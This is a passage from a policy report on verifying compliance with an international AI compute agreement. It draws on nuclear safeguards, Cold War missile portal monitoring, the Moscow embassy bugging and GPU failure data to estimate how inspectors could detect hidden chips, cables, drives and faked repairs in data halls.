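The scanner records only visible surfaces, so it can't find a pipe inside a wall. In 2010 it needed modification before inspectors could take it back into contaminated cells, where a second scan would have been most useful. Few inspectors could use it. Bean and colleagues reported in 2009 that the IAEA had three of the older units, one of them kept at Rokkasho, and that perhaps 30 of the roughly 40 inspectors trained on the scanner were still at the agency. *New Tools for Facility Change Detection through 3D-Sensing for IAEA Safeguards* (Hall and Duchene, 2015) still described the technology as cumbersome and too expensive for wide use.

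Rokkasho shows that inspectors can check a very large and complicated plant if they start early, set priorities and have the builder's help. It provides little evidence about whether they could catch a builder who wanted to deceive them. Japan gave the IAEA early access and helped pay for the work, so the project did not measure how often inspectors would find a deliberately hidden pipe.

At Rokkasho, the most sensitive drawings stayed at the plant in a controlled area, under the seals of both the IAEA and Japan. This arrangement should transfer easily to data halls. An AI operator could keep its network plans the same way, so inspectors could consult them without taking copies home.

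### The embassy in Moscow

The best-known case of a hostile builder is the US embassy office building in Moscow. Officials quoted in NZPA-AFP's *New Moscow compound riddled with 'bugs'* traced the bugging to a 1972 decision to assemble much of the building from sections made at a Soviet site that Americans could not inspect. Construction began in 1979, while the Soviet Union was building its own embassy in Washington. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compares how the two countries guarded their sites.

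| | Soviet embassy in Washington | US embassy in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Workers poured all of it on site | Soviet factories cast sections elsewhere, with no US supervision |
| Materials | Soviet staff inspected everything before use | Checks were looser, and keeping up the pace of construction came first |
| Supervision | About 30 people watched 100 workers | 20 to 30 people watched 600 to 800 workers |
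| Drawings | Labels such as "office area" | Names for almost every office, which showed where the sensitive rooms were |
| Cameras | Several, inside and outside | "Mishaps" soon disabled them |

Each Soviet supervisor watched three or four workers, while each American supervisor watched between 20 and 40. US intelligence agencies accepted this partly because they believed they could neutralise any listening devices they found. They had signs of extensive bugging by 1982, but Soviet labourers stayed on the site until the summer of 1985.

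The main inspection began only then. Technical teams worked around the clock in silence, often without light or heating, and found listening devices throughout the structure. The Senate committee concluded that only demolition could guarantee a secure building. Experts thought it would take two to five years just to learn whether anyone could neutralise the devices, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *SPYING. Panel*. In December 1991, the head of the Soviet security service gave the US ambassador the bugging plans, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* recounts. American workers eventually replaced the top of the building with new secure floors. The building opened in 2000, 27 years after the project began.

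The late inspection in Moscow found many devices, but the Americans couldn't show that none were left, even though they owned the building and could cut into any wall. Under an AI agreement, finding one hidden cable might be enough to prove a violation, but inspectors would usually have to certify that an honest operator's hall has none. They would also have much less freedom to drill in a working AI hall.

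However, 1,000 hidden AI chips would be easier to find than the embassy's microphones. A microphone in a steel beam needs almost no power, whereas a rack of AI servers uses tens of kilowatts and has to get rid of the same amount of heat. A fibre inside a concrete floor would be about as hard to find as the microphones were.

### How the United States builds secure rooms now

Since 2010, US intelligence agencies have followed a directive called ICD 705 when building rooms for handling their most sensitive secrets. Its rules address the kinds of failures that occurred in Moscow. Before work starts, an official must approve a construction security plan that covers who may enter the site and how materials reach it. At sites abroad, the plan can require security-cleared American guards and specially trained technicians who watch the workers and look for planted devices. Builders may have to choose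 materials at random from a supplier's stock so that a spy can't predict which ones they will use.

The technical standards also limit what crosses the walls. If a duct opening is larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres), builders generally have to fit bars or a grille, with a hatch for checking them later. The accrediting official compares the finished room with the approved plan before anyone may use it.

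These rules assume that the future user of the room controls its construction. In an AI hall, the operator controls construction and is also the party under suspicion. The verifier would therefore need more of its own people on site than the Americans had in Moscow, and the operator would want to be sure that those people did not plant anything. Both sides could photograph each wall and floor before the builders close it, and each keep a hash of the pictures.

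Most AI halls already exist, so this would come too late for them. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that a secure American AI project needs a new data centre, because "security can't be bolted on later". Their aim is to stop foreign spies from stealing or sabotaging a US project, so their conclusion does not rule out the kind of retrofit that Cankaya proposes. Inspectors can count chips in an old building, which is enough if the agreement requires only a chip count. But if the agreement depends on knowing that no cable bypasses the network taps, the embassy case suggests that doubts about an old building could remain indefinitely.

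### The same check in an AI hall

A hall declared at 50 megawatts could run roughly 41,700 H100s, based on MIRI's figure of about 6 megawatts for 5,000 of them. With four eight-chip servers to a rack, they would fill about 1,300 racks.

The inspectors would start with the drawings of the structure, power supply, cooling and cabling, and mark every point where something passes through the walls, floor or roof. They would then walk through the building and measure it inside and out. If one side of the building is 100 metres long, but the rooms, corridors and walls along it add up to only 94, six metres are unaccounted for. That gap could hide enough chips for a banned run. The 390 H100s that could finish one within a month would fill only 13 racks, which would need about 40 square metres, assuming three per rack including the aisles.

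Inspectors would then scan the hall with a laser, ideally once before the racks are installed, with the floor panels up, and again when the hall is full. To check behind the surfaces, they could use ground-penetrating radar, which sends radio pulses into a floor or wall and records the reflections. According to Jung and colleagues, it can reach up to 15 metres into dry concrete or granite, but sometimes less than one metre into wet clay. They show a scan that reveals a metal box under a floor. A thin glass fibre in a plastic tube would probably be much harder to detect, especially among steel reinforcement.

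Cables need a different approach from chips. If each chip had only one network cable, the hall would contain about 41,700 of them, not counting the links between switches. Inspectors who traced 300 at random would have less than a 1 percent chance of choosing the single cable that bypasses a tap. But any cable that carries data out has to cross the hall's boundary, so inspectors could check every opening in the walls, floor and roof, follow everything that passes through, and trace only a sample of the cables that stay inside. Rokkasho's inspectors set priorities in much the same way. To test a fibre, inspectors could send a pulse of light down it and time the reflections, which would show its length and any splices.

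Ducts need the same complete check, because a cable can run through them. Inspectors would look inside with a camera on a rod and then fit grilles, so that anything added later would have to pass a barrier they could see.

The final physical step is to count the racks and chips. Checking that the listed chips are present does not reveal extra ones, so inspectors also have to open racks and compare their contents with the declaration. If the operator had put undeclared servers in 13 of the 1,300 racks, opening 300 at random would give about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. If all the undeclared servers were in a single rack, the chance would be only 23 percent. It would therefore make sense to open every rack once and check random samples of racks afterwards.

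### A 50-megawatt hall that draws 55

Hidden machines also need electricity, so the inspectors would compare the hall's consumption with its declared load. Suppose the operator has declared 50 megawatts and the meter on the grid connection reads 55. If the 50 covered only the computers, the other 5 could be going to the cooling and power equipment rather than to hidden machines. The declaration therefore has to list the computers separately from everything else. It also has to allow for the weather, because cooling usually takes more electricity on a hot day.

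If the 50 megawatts covered the whole hall, the declaration is 5 megawatts too low. A meter accurate to 1 percent would be wrong by only about half a megawatt, so measurement error can't explain the gap. Five megawatts would run about 4,200 H100s, which could complete a banned training run in less than three days. But the reading doesn't show whether the extra power went to undeclared chips, extra chillers, backup batteries recharging for a few hours, or declared chips working harder than the operator predicted.

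Measuring the heat a hall gives off helps inspectors check whether it was built as declared. In a water-cooled hall, they can calculate the heat from the water's flow rate and temperature rise. Carrying away 50 megawatts with a rise of 10 degrees Celsius takes about 1.2 tonnes of water a second. At the same flow, 55 megawatts would raise the temperature by 11 degrees. If the thermometers at the inlet and outlet were each off by a tenth of a degree in opposite directions, the result would be wrong by about 1 megawatt, so inspectors could still detect the extra 5 megawatts.

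The inspectors could also put meters on the racks. In a simplified case, the readings would point to different places to look:

| Grid meter | Heat leaving the hall | Rack meters | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW too high | 5 MW too high | As declared | Extra cooling equipment, power losses, or hidden machines on another circuit |
| 5 MW too high | 5 MW too high | 5 MW too high | Declared chips running harder, or undeclared servers in the racks |
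| As declared | 5 MW too high | As declared | Hidden machines with a second power line or a generator |
| As declared | As declared | As declared | An honest hall, or hidden machines running while declared ones are idle |

Inspectors could also ask the operator to switch off part of the hall. If the operator shuts down racks that draw 10 megawatts and the grid meter falls by 15, something else has shut down too. If the operator shuts down every declared rack and the hall still draws 5 megawatts more than expected, inspectors can trace the circuits that are still live. They would have to run the test without warning, since an operator that expected it could turn off the hidden machines the day before.

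Matching readings do not rule out hidden chips. An operator allowed 50 megawatts could run the declared chips at 45 and use the other 5 for hidden ones. To catch this, inspectors would have to know how hard the declared chips were working, from records of their work or perhaps from the pattern of their power use. A small cluster could go unnoticed even if the operator did not cut power to the declared chips. The 390 H100s in the hidden room would draw about 0.47 megawatts, which is less than the error of a 1 percent meter on a 50-megawatt supply. A hidden room with its own power and cooling would not show up in the hall's readings. The balance is therefore a good test for thousands of undeclared chips, but not for a few hundred.

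### Hidden rooms and the people who build them

The power metering that Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025 would help detect a hidden room that shares the site's electricity. But to decide whether 55 megawatts is suspicious, the verifier has to predict how much power a given job on a given cluster should use, and Baker and colleagues list this important part of the method as unsolved. They expect that states could evade this kind of monitoring until research on such problems makes substantial progress.

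They also propose whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which need much less preparation. These could be especially useful for finding hidden rooms, because workers have to pour the concrete, connect the power and install the cooling. Baker and colleagues warn that the results would depend on how many accomplices there were and how loyal they stayed. By that reasoning, a room that took 50 workers to build is much more likely to be revealed than a fibre that one technician laid.

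The construction of the US embassy in Moscow provides some support for this idea. Robert Lamb, an assistant secretary of state, told Congress that construction staff had passed on information about bugs while the bugs were being brought in, but the work continued anyway. An agreement would have to let the verifier stop construction when such a report arrived, or at least keep the builders from closing the walls until inspectors had looked.

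### A building that changes every few months

An operator may replace whole rows of racks when new chips arrive, and change the cooling and power supply to suit them. Each time, part of the original inspection goes out of date. There is a partial precedent at Onkalo, a deep underground disposal site for spent nuclear fuel that Finland has been excavating. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart et al., 2025) describes how inspectors have used laser scanners there since 2014. After each new section of tunnel is excavated, they scan it from fixed positions and add the scan to a reference model. On later visits they use a mobile scanner to quickly detect changes from that model.

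This shows that inspectors can keep a model up to date for ten years while construction continues. But a tunnel mostly grows at one end, and its finished stretches should not change much, whereas the operator of a data hall alters parts that inspectors have already checked. If the operator replaced a quarter of the 1,300 racks, a new scan would highlight about 325 changed racks, and all the changes might be legitimate. Former IAEA inspectors at the workshop that Bean and colleagues describe already wanted better ways to pick out the changes that matter for safeguards.

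The operator could help by declaring each alteration in advance, with its exact location, so that software could filter out the expected changes and leave inspectors the rest. The operator would also have to pause before closing a floor or wall, as the builders at Rokkasho closed cells only after inspectors had rechecked a sample. That would slow every refit, and operators would want a firm limit on the wait.

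A trial during a real refit would show how much it matters when inspectors arrive. The builders could secretly make 20 undeclared additions, such as a fibre under the floor, extra servers in a rack and a small room behind a false wall. One team of inspectors would follow the work from the first drawings, while a second would arrive after the builders had closed the last panel. Both would report everything they thought was undeclared, and a third party would check their reports against the true list to identify false alarms. If the first team found 18 of the additions and the second found only 10, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

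The second team's score matters more for existing halls. If it came close to the first team's, those halls could join an agreement after one thorough inspection. If it were much lower, governments would have to decide whether to open up the floors and walls, or to apply only rules to old halls that would still work if a cable were hidden there.

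## Can a guarded gate catch something as small as a chip?

Once inspectors know what a hall contains, they have to check what people bring in and take out. The usual precedent is the portal monitoring of missile plants under treaties such as START. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, monitored each other's plants for almost 13 years, which is good evidence that rivals can make such an arrangement work. But their inspectors were looking for missiles and rocket stages several metres long. There is much less evidence on small objects, mostly calculations and one alleged smuggling scheme.

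### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The history *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that they could be told apart by the number of stages, two in the SS-20 and three in the SS-25, and by the length of the second stage, 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25.

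The United States therefore wanted to check the missiles that left Votkinsk. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. From July 1988, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant. The inspectors watched the gates around the clock and patrolled the fences, but they could not enter the plants.

Votkinsk had a 4.7-kilometre perimeter, and one road and one rail line ran through its portal. A duty officer and three inspectors worked each shift. Magna had a portal and two other exits, and 400 to 500 vehicles a week drove in and out.

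The inspectors could handle this traffic because they ignored most of it. In December 1989, the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which set out the procedures in detail. At Votkinsk, inspectors looked inside railcars and trucks with room for a cargo at least 14 metres long, and let smaller ones through. At Magna, the threshold was first 3.68 metres, and the memorandum lowered it to 3.25 metres. The cargo also had to be at least 1.02 metres in diameter to trigger an inspection.

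The memorandum contained other exemptions. Inspectors did not weigh vehicles at either plant. Vehicles entered Magna unchecked, and passenger cars could leave through the side exits without inspection. Trucks carrying explosives such as nitroglycerin left without stopping, although the Soviet inspectors could measure each type of truck once.

The technology also took longer than planned. Ritter (2019), in *A Nuclear Weapons Treaty Died Today*, recalls arriving at Votkinsk as an inspector with little more than a clipboard. The centre that would run the monitoring equipment took nearly ten months to install, and until then the inspectors squeezed into railcars with tape measures. The Americans gave up on the rail scales, which were too complex and hard to maintain. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a canister and have the Soviets open it.

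Those openings relied on chance, as random chip counts do. If 80 missiles left in a year and one was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10 percent chance of finding it. If ten were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67 percent.

### How START screened a vehicle

START used the same approach, and monitoring under it began at Votkinsk in January 1995. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* describes how the American equipment would screen a vehicle at the portal:

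1. Sensors in or beside the road detect the vehicle and alert the inspectors in an operations centre.
2. Traffic lights and a barrier control its passage through the screening area.
3. Infrared beams or cameras help the inspectors judge its length.
4. If it is too small to contain a missile, they let it go without further inspection.
5. If it is large enough, they may stop it and inspect it.

The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol* covers the last step. The host had to announce a large vehicle at least 30 minutes before it reached the portal and declare whether it contained a missile. If the host said it did not, it also chose how to prove this. The inspectors might measure the cargo space, weigh the vehicle or look inside. The inspection ended if, for example, the vehicle was too light to hold a missile.

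The Americans could install video cameras along the fence, up to 50 metres apart, with motion detectors and lights. A perimeter as long as the one at Votkinsk would need about 94 cameras. Inspectors could also put seals on unused gates.

START did not allow X-rays, but each SS-25 leaving the plant had a unique identifier for the inspectors to record, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the US defence agency that did the monitoring. New START, the 2010 treaty that replaced START, dropped permanent monitoring at Votkinsk. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the Bush administration had already left it out of a November 2008 proposal to Russia.

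### The railcar that waited eight days

The INF Treaty gave the Americans the right to X-ray missiles leaving Votkinsk. Their machine, CargoScan, would measure the second stage inside a closed canister. They declared it ready in February 1990, but Soviet officials objected to its operating procedures, its safety rules and the way it stored data on magnetic tape. The Soviets also worried that the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel or reveal its design, as a former inspector recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015).

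On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory. The inspectors measured the canister and asked for a scan, and the Soviets refused. By agreement, the railcar went into an inspection building beside the gate, where both sides watched it while their governments negotiated. The factory's managers worried about fines for late delivery, which they put at $27,000.

On 9 March, the Soviets opened the canister at the Americans' request. The inspectors shone flashlights inside and saw three stages, which suggested an SS-25. The Soviets then took the missile away without a scan, and two more missiles left unscanned the same day. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns but kept the machine effective. Scanning began by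 the end of the month. The Americans called the incident an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

Ritter blames the early trouble on the treaty's timing. The Soviets disclosed the similarity between the missiles only in November 1987, a month before the signing, so the negotiators left the technical details for later. An AI agreement could avoid a similar dispute by settling in advance what a scanner may record and what happens if one side objects. The inspectors at Votkinsk could also check the missile by looking into the canister. At a data hall, the equivalent would be to open the box and search it by hand.

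The memorandum also shows how much a host may restrict a scan to protect its secrets. CargoScan could image only an agreed zone around the second stage, and the inspectors had to erase any image that went beyond it. If the inspectors could not repair a breakdown within four hours, the railcar could usually leave unscanned, with exceptions such as a fault the Soviets had caused.

A four-hour limit would be risky at a data hall, because an operator who heard that the scanner had failed could load a truck with chips and wait out the limit. It would be safer to hold the truck on camera until the scanner worked again or inspectors had searched the cargo, although every breakdown would then delay an honest operator's shipments.

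### From a railcar to a coat pocket

Even the smallest cargo can matter at a data hall. Suppose an AI chip, mounted on its circuit board and packed in a padded box, takes up 4 litres. The 390 H100s that could finish a banned training run within a month would fit into less than 1.6 cubic metres. A van with a cargo space 3 metres long could carry them, and the inspectors at Votkinsk or Magna would have let it leave unopened.

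Guards at a data hall would need to check people as carefully as vehicles. A missile stage is too big for a person to carry, so the treaty procedures dealt with vehicles and their cargo. But a technician could carry two AI chips in a bag. Removing 390 chips this way would take 195 trips, or about two a day for three months.

Random searches would work well against so many trips. If guards searched one person in 20 and found the chips in half of those searches, they would have a 2.5 percent chance of stopping any one trip and about a 99 percent chance of stopping at least one of 195. A person who made a single trip with a storage drive would have at most a 2.5 percent chance of being caught, and probably less, because a drive is easier to hide.

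A single drive could undo much of the work of controlling the hall's data links. Someone who carries a one-terabyte model through the door in one minute moves the data more than a million times faster than a link limited to 100 kilobits per second.

Inspectors at the gate would also have to check traffic in both directions. The inspectors at Magna could let vehicles in freely because they were looking for something the plant might produce. At an AI hall, chips going out could supply a secret cluster, and chips or drives coming in could support forbidden work inside. The simplest rule to enforce would be a ban on carrying storage in or out, but repairs would require exceptions.

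The size of the objects also affects where the gate should be. Someone could throw a drive over a campus fence, and a camera that easily detects a climber might miss it. A windowless hall with a few doors is a much better barrier, so it would make sense to put the strictest checks at the hall's doors and loading dock, and to use the outer fence mainly to keep trucks on the approved route.

### A loading dock with 20 trucks a day

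Suppose a hall has 8,192 chips and 20 trucks make deliveries each day. The operator wants to remove 82 chips, or 1 percent. Inspectors choose trucks at random on the way out, after the operator has closed the doors, and search them.

The result depends on how well the inspectors search. The detection rates used here, which are only illustrative, are 95 percent for all 82 chips together, 60 percent for a lot of about eight, and 20 percent for a single hidden chip. Each lot travels in a different truck.

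| Share of trucks searched | Chance of detection, one load of 82 | Ten lots of about eight | 82 single chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 46% | 81% |
| 25% | 24% | 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 48% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The operator does best here to send everything at once, because that gives the inspectors only one opportunity to find it. If they search one truck in ten, the chance of detection is 9.5 percent, just below the 10 percent needed in the earlier deterrence example. Splitting the load into single chips would help the operator only if a search missed a single chip about 99 times out of 100. That might happen if a technician hid each chip inside legitimate equipment and the inspectors only glanced at the boxes.

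Searching every truck would remove most of the advantage the operator gets from using a single load. If two inspectors needed half an hour for each truck, searching 20 trucks a day would take 20 inspector-hours, compared with two for a random tenth of them. That is manageable at one dock but would be harder across a campus with many docks.

A random recount of 300 chips would probably reveal a theft of 82, so the gate does not have to catch every theft. At MIRI's assumed speeds, 82 H100s would need about 143 days to complete a banned run, so a recount every 90 days would usually come in time. But 390 H100s could finish two months before the next recount. The gate therefore matters most for thefts of several hundred chips, which are also the easiest to find in a truck.

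A recount would not reveal that someone had brought in a drive. If inspectors searched one truck in ten and had a 5 percent chance of finding a drive in a truck they searched, they would catch only one drive in 200. Searching every truck would raise that to one in 20, so they would also need a better search method.

### What scales, scanners, labels and searches would find

The usefulness of each method depends on the size of the object. The following comparison assumes that a server weighs 130 kilograms, a chip on its board weighs 2 kilograms and a drive weighs less than 100 grams:

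| Method | Whole server | Single chip | Small drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing the truck | Probably finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Weighing each box | Finds it | Might find it | Probably misses it |
| X-raying the cargo | Finds it | Often finds it | Might find it |
| Checking serial numbers | Finds simple swaps | Finds simple swaps | Misses an unlisted drive that nobody sees |
| Searching people | Not needed | Probably finds it | Depends on how thorough the search is |

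Weighing worked for missiles because inspectors only had to rule out vehicles that were too light to contain one. On a 20-tonne truck, a scale accurate to 0.1 percent could be wrong by 20 kilograms, the weight of ten chips. Weighing each box separately would be much more precise, but inspectors would have to know what each box should weigh. Under the INF memorandum, a missile's weight could differ from the declared figure by up to 3 percent. On a 130-kilogram server, that tolerance would be 3.9 kilograms, nearly the weight of two chips. An operator could also replace a stolen chip with metal of the same weight.

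An X-ray would expose that trick if the metal looked different from a chip. Inspectors could compare the image with one of an identical server they had already opened. But an X-ray can show only that a drive is present, not whether it is blank or contains a banned model, and it can't show whether a chip the operator calls broken still works.

Secrecy could make X-rays less useful. The INF memorandum limited any Soviet scanner at Magna to a resolution no better than 10 millimetres. That was enough to measure a rocket stage, but a common type of solid-state drive is only 22 millimetres wide and a few millimetres thick. If an AI operator insisted on the same limit to protect the design of its servers, inspectors might not recognise a drive among the other components.

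Serial numbers are quick to check, but a US smuggling case suggests someone could easily fake them. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two others with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026).

The indictment alleges that the group kept non-working replicas in warehouses to convince auditors that the real servers were still there. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes preparations for a US Commerce Department visit in December 2025. One of the defendants and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and reattach them, then packed the replicas in the manufacturer's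 boxes. Gizmodo reports that surveillance cameras recorded them using the hair dryer. A verifier with its own live camera in the warehouse might have noticed the relabeling before the visit.

Prosecutors also allege that about half a billion dollars' worth of servers went to China in roughly three weeks in spring 2025, according to Fortune (2026). A diversion that fast could begin and end between two quarterly counts. If the allegations are true, inspectors should not accept a sticker as proof that a server is real. In a running hall, they could ask the operator to run a short test calculation that a replica would fail. At the gate, they would have to unpack the server and plug it in first.

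Searching people is the most direct way to look for drives, but also the most intrusive. Nuclear plants have an advantage because uranium and plutonium emit radiation that a sensor can detect through a bag. A switched-off drive emits no such signal, and a metal detector would also react to keys and tools. The operator could make searches easier by banning personal electronics and keeping tools and work clothes inside the hall, so that anyone found with a drive would have no ordinary reason for carrying it.

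Even so, if each search had a 50 percent chance of finding a drive, the guards would have to search more than one person in five to exceed the 10 percent chance of detection in the deterrence example. They should choose people by a random method that neither side can predict, because a smuggler who knew the pattern could wait for a safe moment.

### What to measure at a working dock

The American portal in the Soviet Union is a precedent for testing a gate before relying on it. Its prototype came from Sandia National Laboratories' test site for portal monitoring, according to the laboratory's *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*. The discarded rail scales suggest that a test site is not enough, so the trial of seals and cameras in a working hall should also cover the loading dock.

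The most important measurement is how often inspectors find each kind of object, on the way in and on the way out. Over 90 days, 20 trucks a day would make 1,800 visits, and the main door in the earlier example would open 3,600 times, each time for one person. Testers could hide chips in trucks, put extra drives inside replacement servers and carry drives in their clothes. The inspectors should not know when these tests will happen.

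If the testers carried a hidden drive on 60 of the 3,600 trips through the door, fewer than 2 percent of trips would be tests, so the inspectors would have to stay alert through long periods of normal traffic. If the inspectors found 45 of the 60 drives, the true detection rate would probably be between 63 and 84 percent. The organisers should report this rate separately from the rate for chips in trucks, since the combined average could be high even if the result for drives was very poor.

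They would also need to record false alarms and delays. If guards wrongly stopped 1 percent of the people without a hidden drive, they would raise about 35 false alarms in three months. That might be tolerable, but delaying every truck by an extra hour might not be. Both sides should agree before the trial on what counts as success, for example finding at least half the hidden drives without delaying an ordinary truck by more than 30 minutes.

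Some trucks should arrive while the scanner is out of order, to test whether inspectors can hold and search them by hand. The organisers could also show one group of inspectors full X-ray images of the cargo and a second group the same images at a resolution of 10 millimetres. If the first group found 40 of 50 hidden drives and the second only 10, negotiators would know how much detection they were giving up to protect the operator's designs.

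## Can the seal survive daily repairs?

Repairs are the most frequent reason to open a sealed hall. Each time a technician breaks the seal on a server and replaces a part, inspectors have to decide whether their earlier inspection is still valid. Companies that train large models have published failure records from their own clusters, so there is direct evidence on how often this would happen. There is much less evidence on how to supervise the repairs. Nobody has published a full procedure for repairs in an AI hall under treaty monitoring, and the closest practices come from work on nuclear weapons and inspections for counterfeit parts.

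### How often the hardware fails

The best-known record of interruptions comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, which Meta described in 2024. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts that the run used up to 16,384 H100 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or almost eight a day. AI chips and their memory caused more than half of them.

Newer records show similar rates. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips. Memory on the AI chip was the largest cause, at 23 percent of interruptions. Lablup, which makes software for running AI clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers with Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or about 4.9 per 1,000 servers a day. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning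 Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.3 and 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day on two older Meta clusters.

A hall of 100,000 chips would have 12,500 eight-chip servers. At these rates, it would have between 29 and 81 interruptions a day:

| Cluster | Interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | Same rate in a hall of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 run, H100 chips | 3.8 | 47 a day |
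| Meta's later job, about 32,000 chips | 2.3 | 29 a day |
| Lablup's cluster, 504 B200 chips | 4.9 | 61 a day |
| Meta's older clusters, A100 chips | 2.3 and 6.5 | 29 and 81 a day |

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips, or 80 a day. That is nearly three times what their own measured rate implies, but close to the rate on the less reliable of the two older clusters.

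### Restarts, resets and new parts

Many interruptions don't require anyone to open a server. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures that leave the hardware usable from those that need a reset, a repair or a replacement. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 percent in a study of 256 chips. The operator can also fix some of the remaining failures remotely. In Lablup's classification, faults on the links between chips need a chip reset, and a chip that has dropped off its server's internal connection needs a reboot.

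Operators also stop using machines without repairing them. ByteDance would rather remove a whole group of suspect machines quickly than leave thousands of chips idle while it looks for the faulty machine, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 89 of 99 recorded failures in another training cluster were resolved automatically. That figure describes how the jobs recovered, so some of the machines may still have needed a technician later.

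None of these sources gives the number of parts replaced per day, but they allow a rough estimate. If restarts cured between 22.7 and 73 percent of 29 daily interruptions, 8 to 22 would need more than a restart. A second estimate uses IBM's hardware failure rates. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates apply to servers, a hall with 12,500 of them would have 8 to 21 failures a day.

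The close agreement is partly luck. The first range includes resets that need no new part, and at 81 interruptions a day its upper end would be 63. Cables add a little more work. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057 percent of the links between servers and switches in Alibaba's network failed each month. At that rate, with one such link per chip, about two links would fail each day.

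A reasonable working estimate is therefore 20 hands-on repairs a day, or 1,800 in the 90 days between inspections. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

None of these rates comes from a rack-scale system, which adds to the uncertainty. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack so that they work as a single unit. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* warns that a problem can affect several connected trays, which operators may then have to manage together. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) singles out downtime from the backplane, the shared wiring that joins the trays. A hall of such racks might need fewer visits, but each could expose more hardware.

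### Honest operators open healthy machines

A dishonest operator could invent a fault as an excuse to open a server. Inspectors probably could not detect this from the number of repairs, because ordinary maintenance is erratic and often mistaken.

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its machines, each of which has more than 100 replaceable parts. Monitoring software takes a faulty machine offline, and tests run for many hours. For a suspected processor fault, the technician first removes and reconnects the processor, then replaces it if the tests still fail, and finally replaces the motherboard. In one type of case, a faulty memory module also slowed a data connection, and Google's older diagnostic rules called for repairs to both.

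Software problems can look like broken hardware too. Two software and compatibility problems accounted for about 60 percent of repairs to one large operator's network cards, according to *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026).

The failure rate also changes a lot over time. On one of Meta's older clusters, Kokolis and colleagues saw it vary between about 2.5 and 17.5 per 1,000 server-days within a year. In a hall of 12,500 servers, that would be 31 to 219 failures a day, so one invented fault a day would not stand out. It is also normal for the same machine to have trouble repeatedly. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a large job. The verifier therefore has to check individual repairs, because statistics on the whole hall will reveal only very clumsy cheating.

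### One repair, from the ticket to the new seal

A monitored repair could combine Google's routine with the access monitoring in Cankaya's draft. Suppose an AI chip in rack 14 has stopped responding.

1. The operator tries a restart and a reset. If both fail, it sends the verifier a fault ticket with the server's serial number, the test results and the part it wants to replace.
2. A technician and an inspector enter together. If the work needs a specialist from the chip's vendor, an escort stays with that person throughout the visit.
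3. They check the server's seal against the photograph from the last visit. The technician opens the server under a camera and removes the chip, while the inspector watches and touches nothing.
4. Before anyone installs the new chip, inspectors compare it with a reference unit that they have already examined. They check its weight, its markings and an X-ray image.
5. The old chip goes into a locked cage under both sides' seals, or into a shredder while both sides watch.
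6. The server goes through its tests again. If it passes, the inspector fits a new seal and photographs it. If it fails, the pair returns and repeats the work.
7. Both sides sign an updated record that links the ticket, the video, the two serial numbers and the new seal.

The verifier, the operator and the vendor may disagree about what to do with the old part. A chip that the operator calls broken might still work, so the verifier wants proof that it was destroyed or a place to keep it. A broken storage drive may hold model weights, so the operator wants to shred it before it leaves the building. The vendor may want either part back to find out why it failed. A cage inside the hall could hold parts until all three agree, but it would gradually fill with hardware that someone might restore.

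The sixth step, testing, complicates the usual practice of sealing a machine as soon as the work is done, because testing can take many hours and the technician may have to open the server again afterwards. Inspectors could use a temporary seal or rely on a camera until the server passes.

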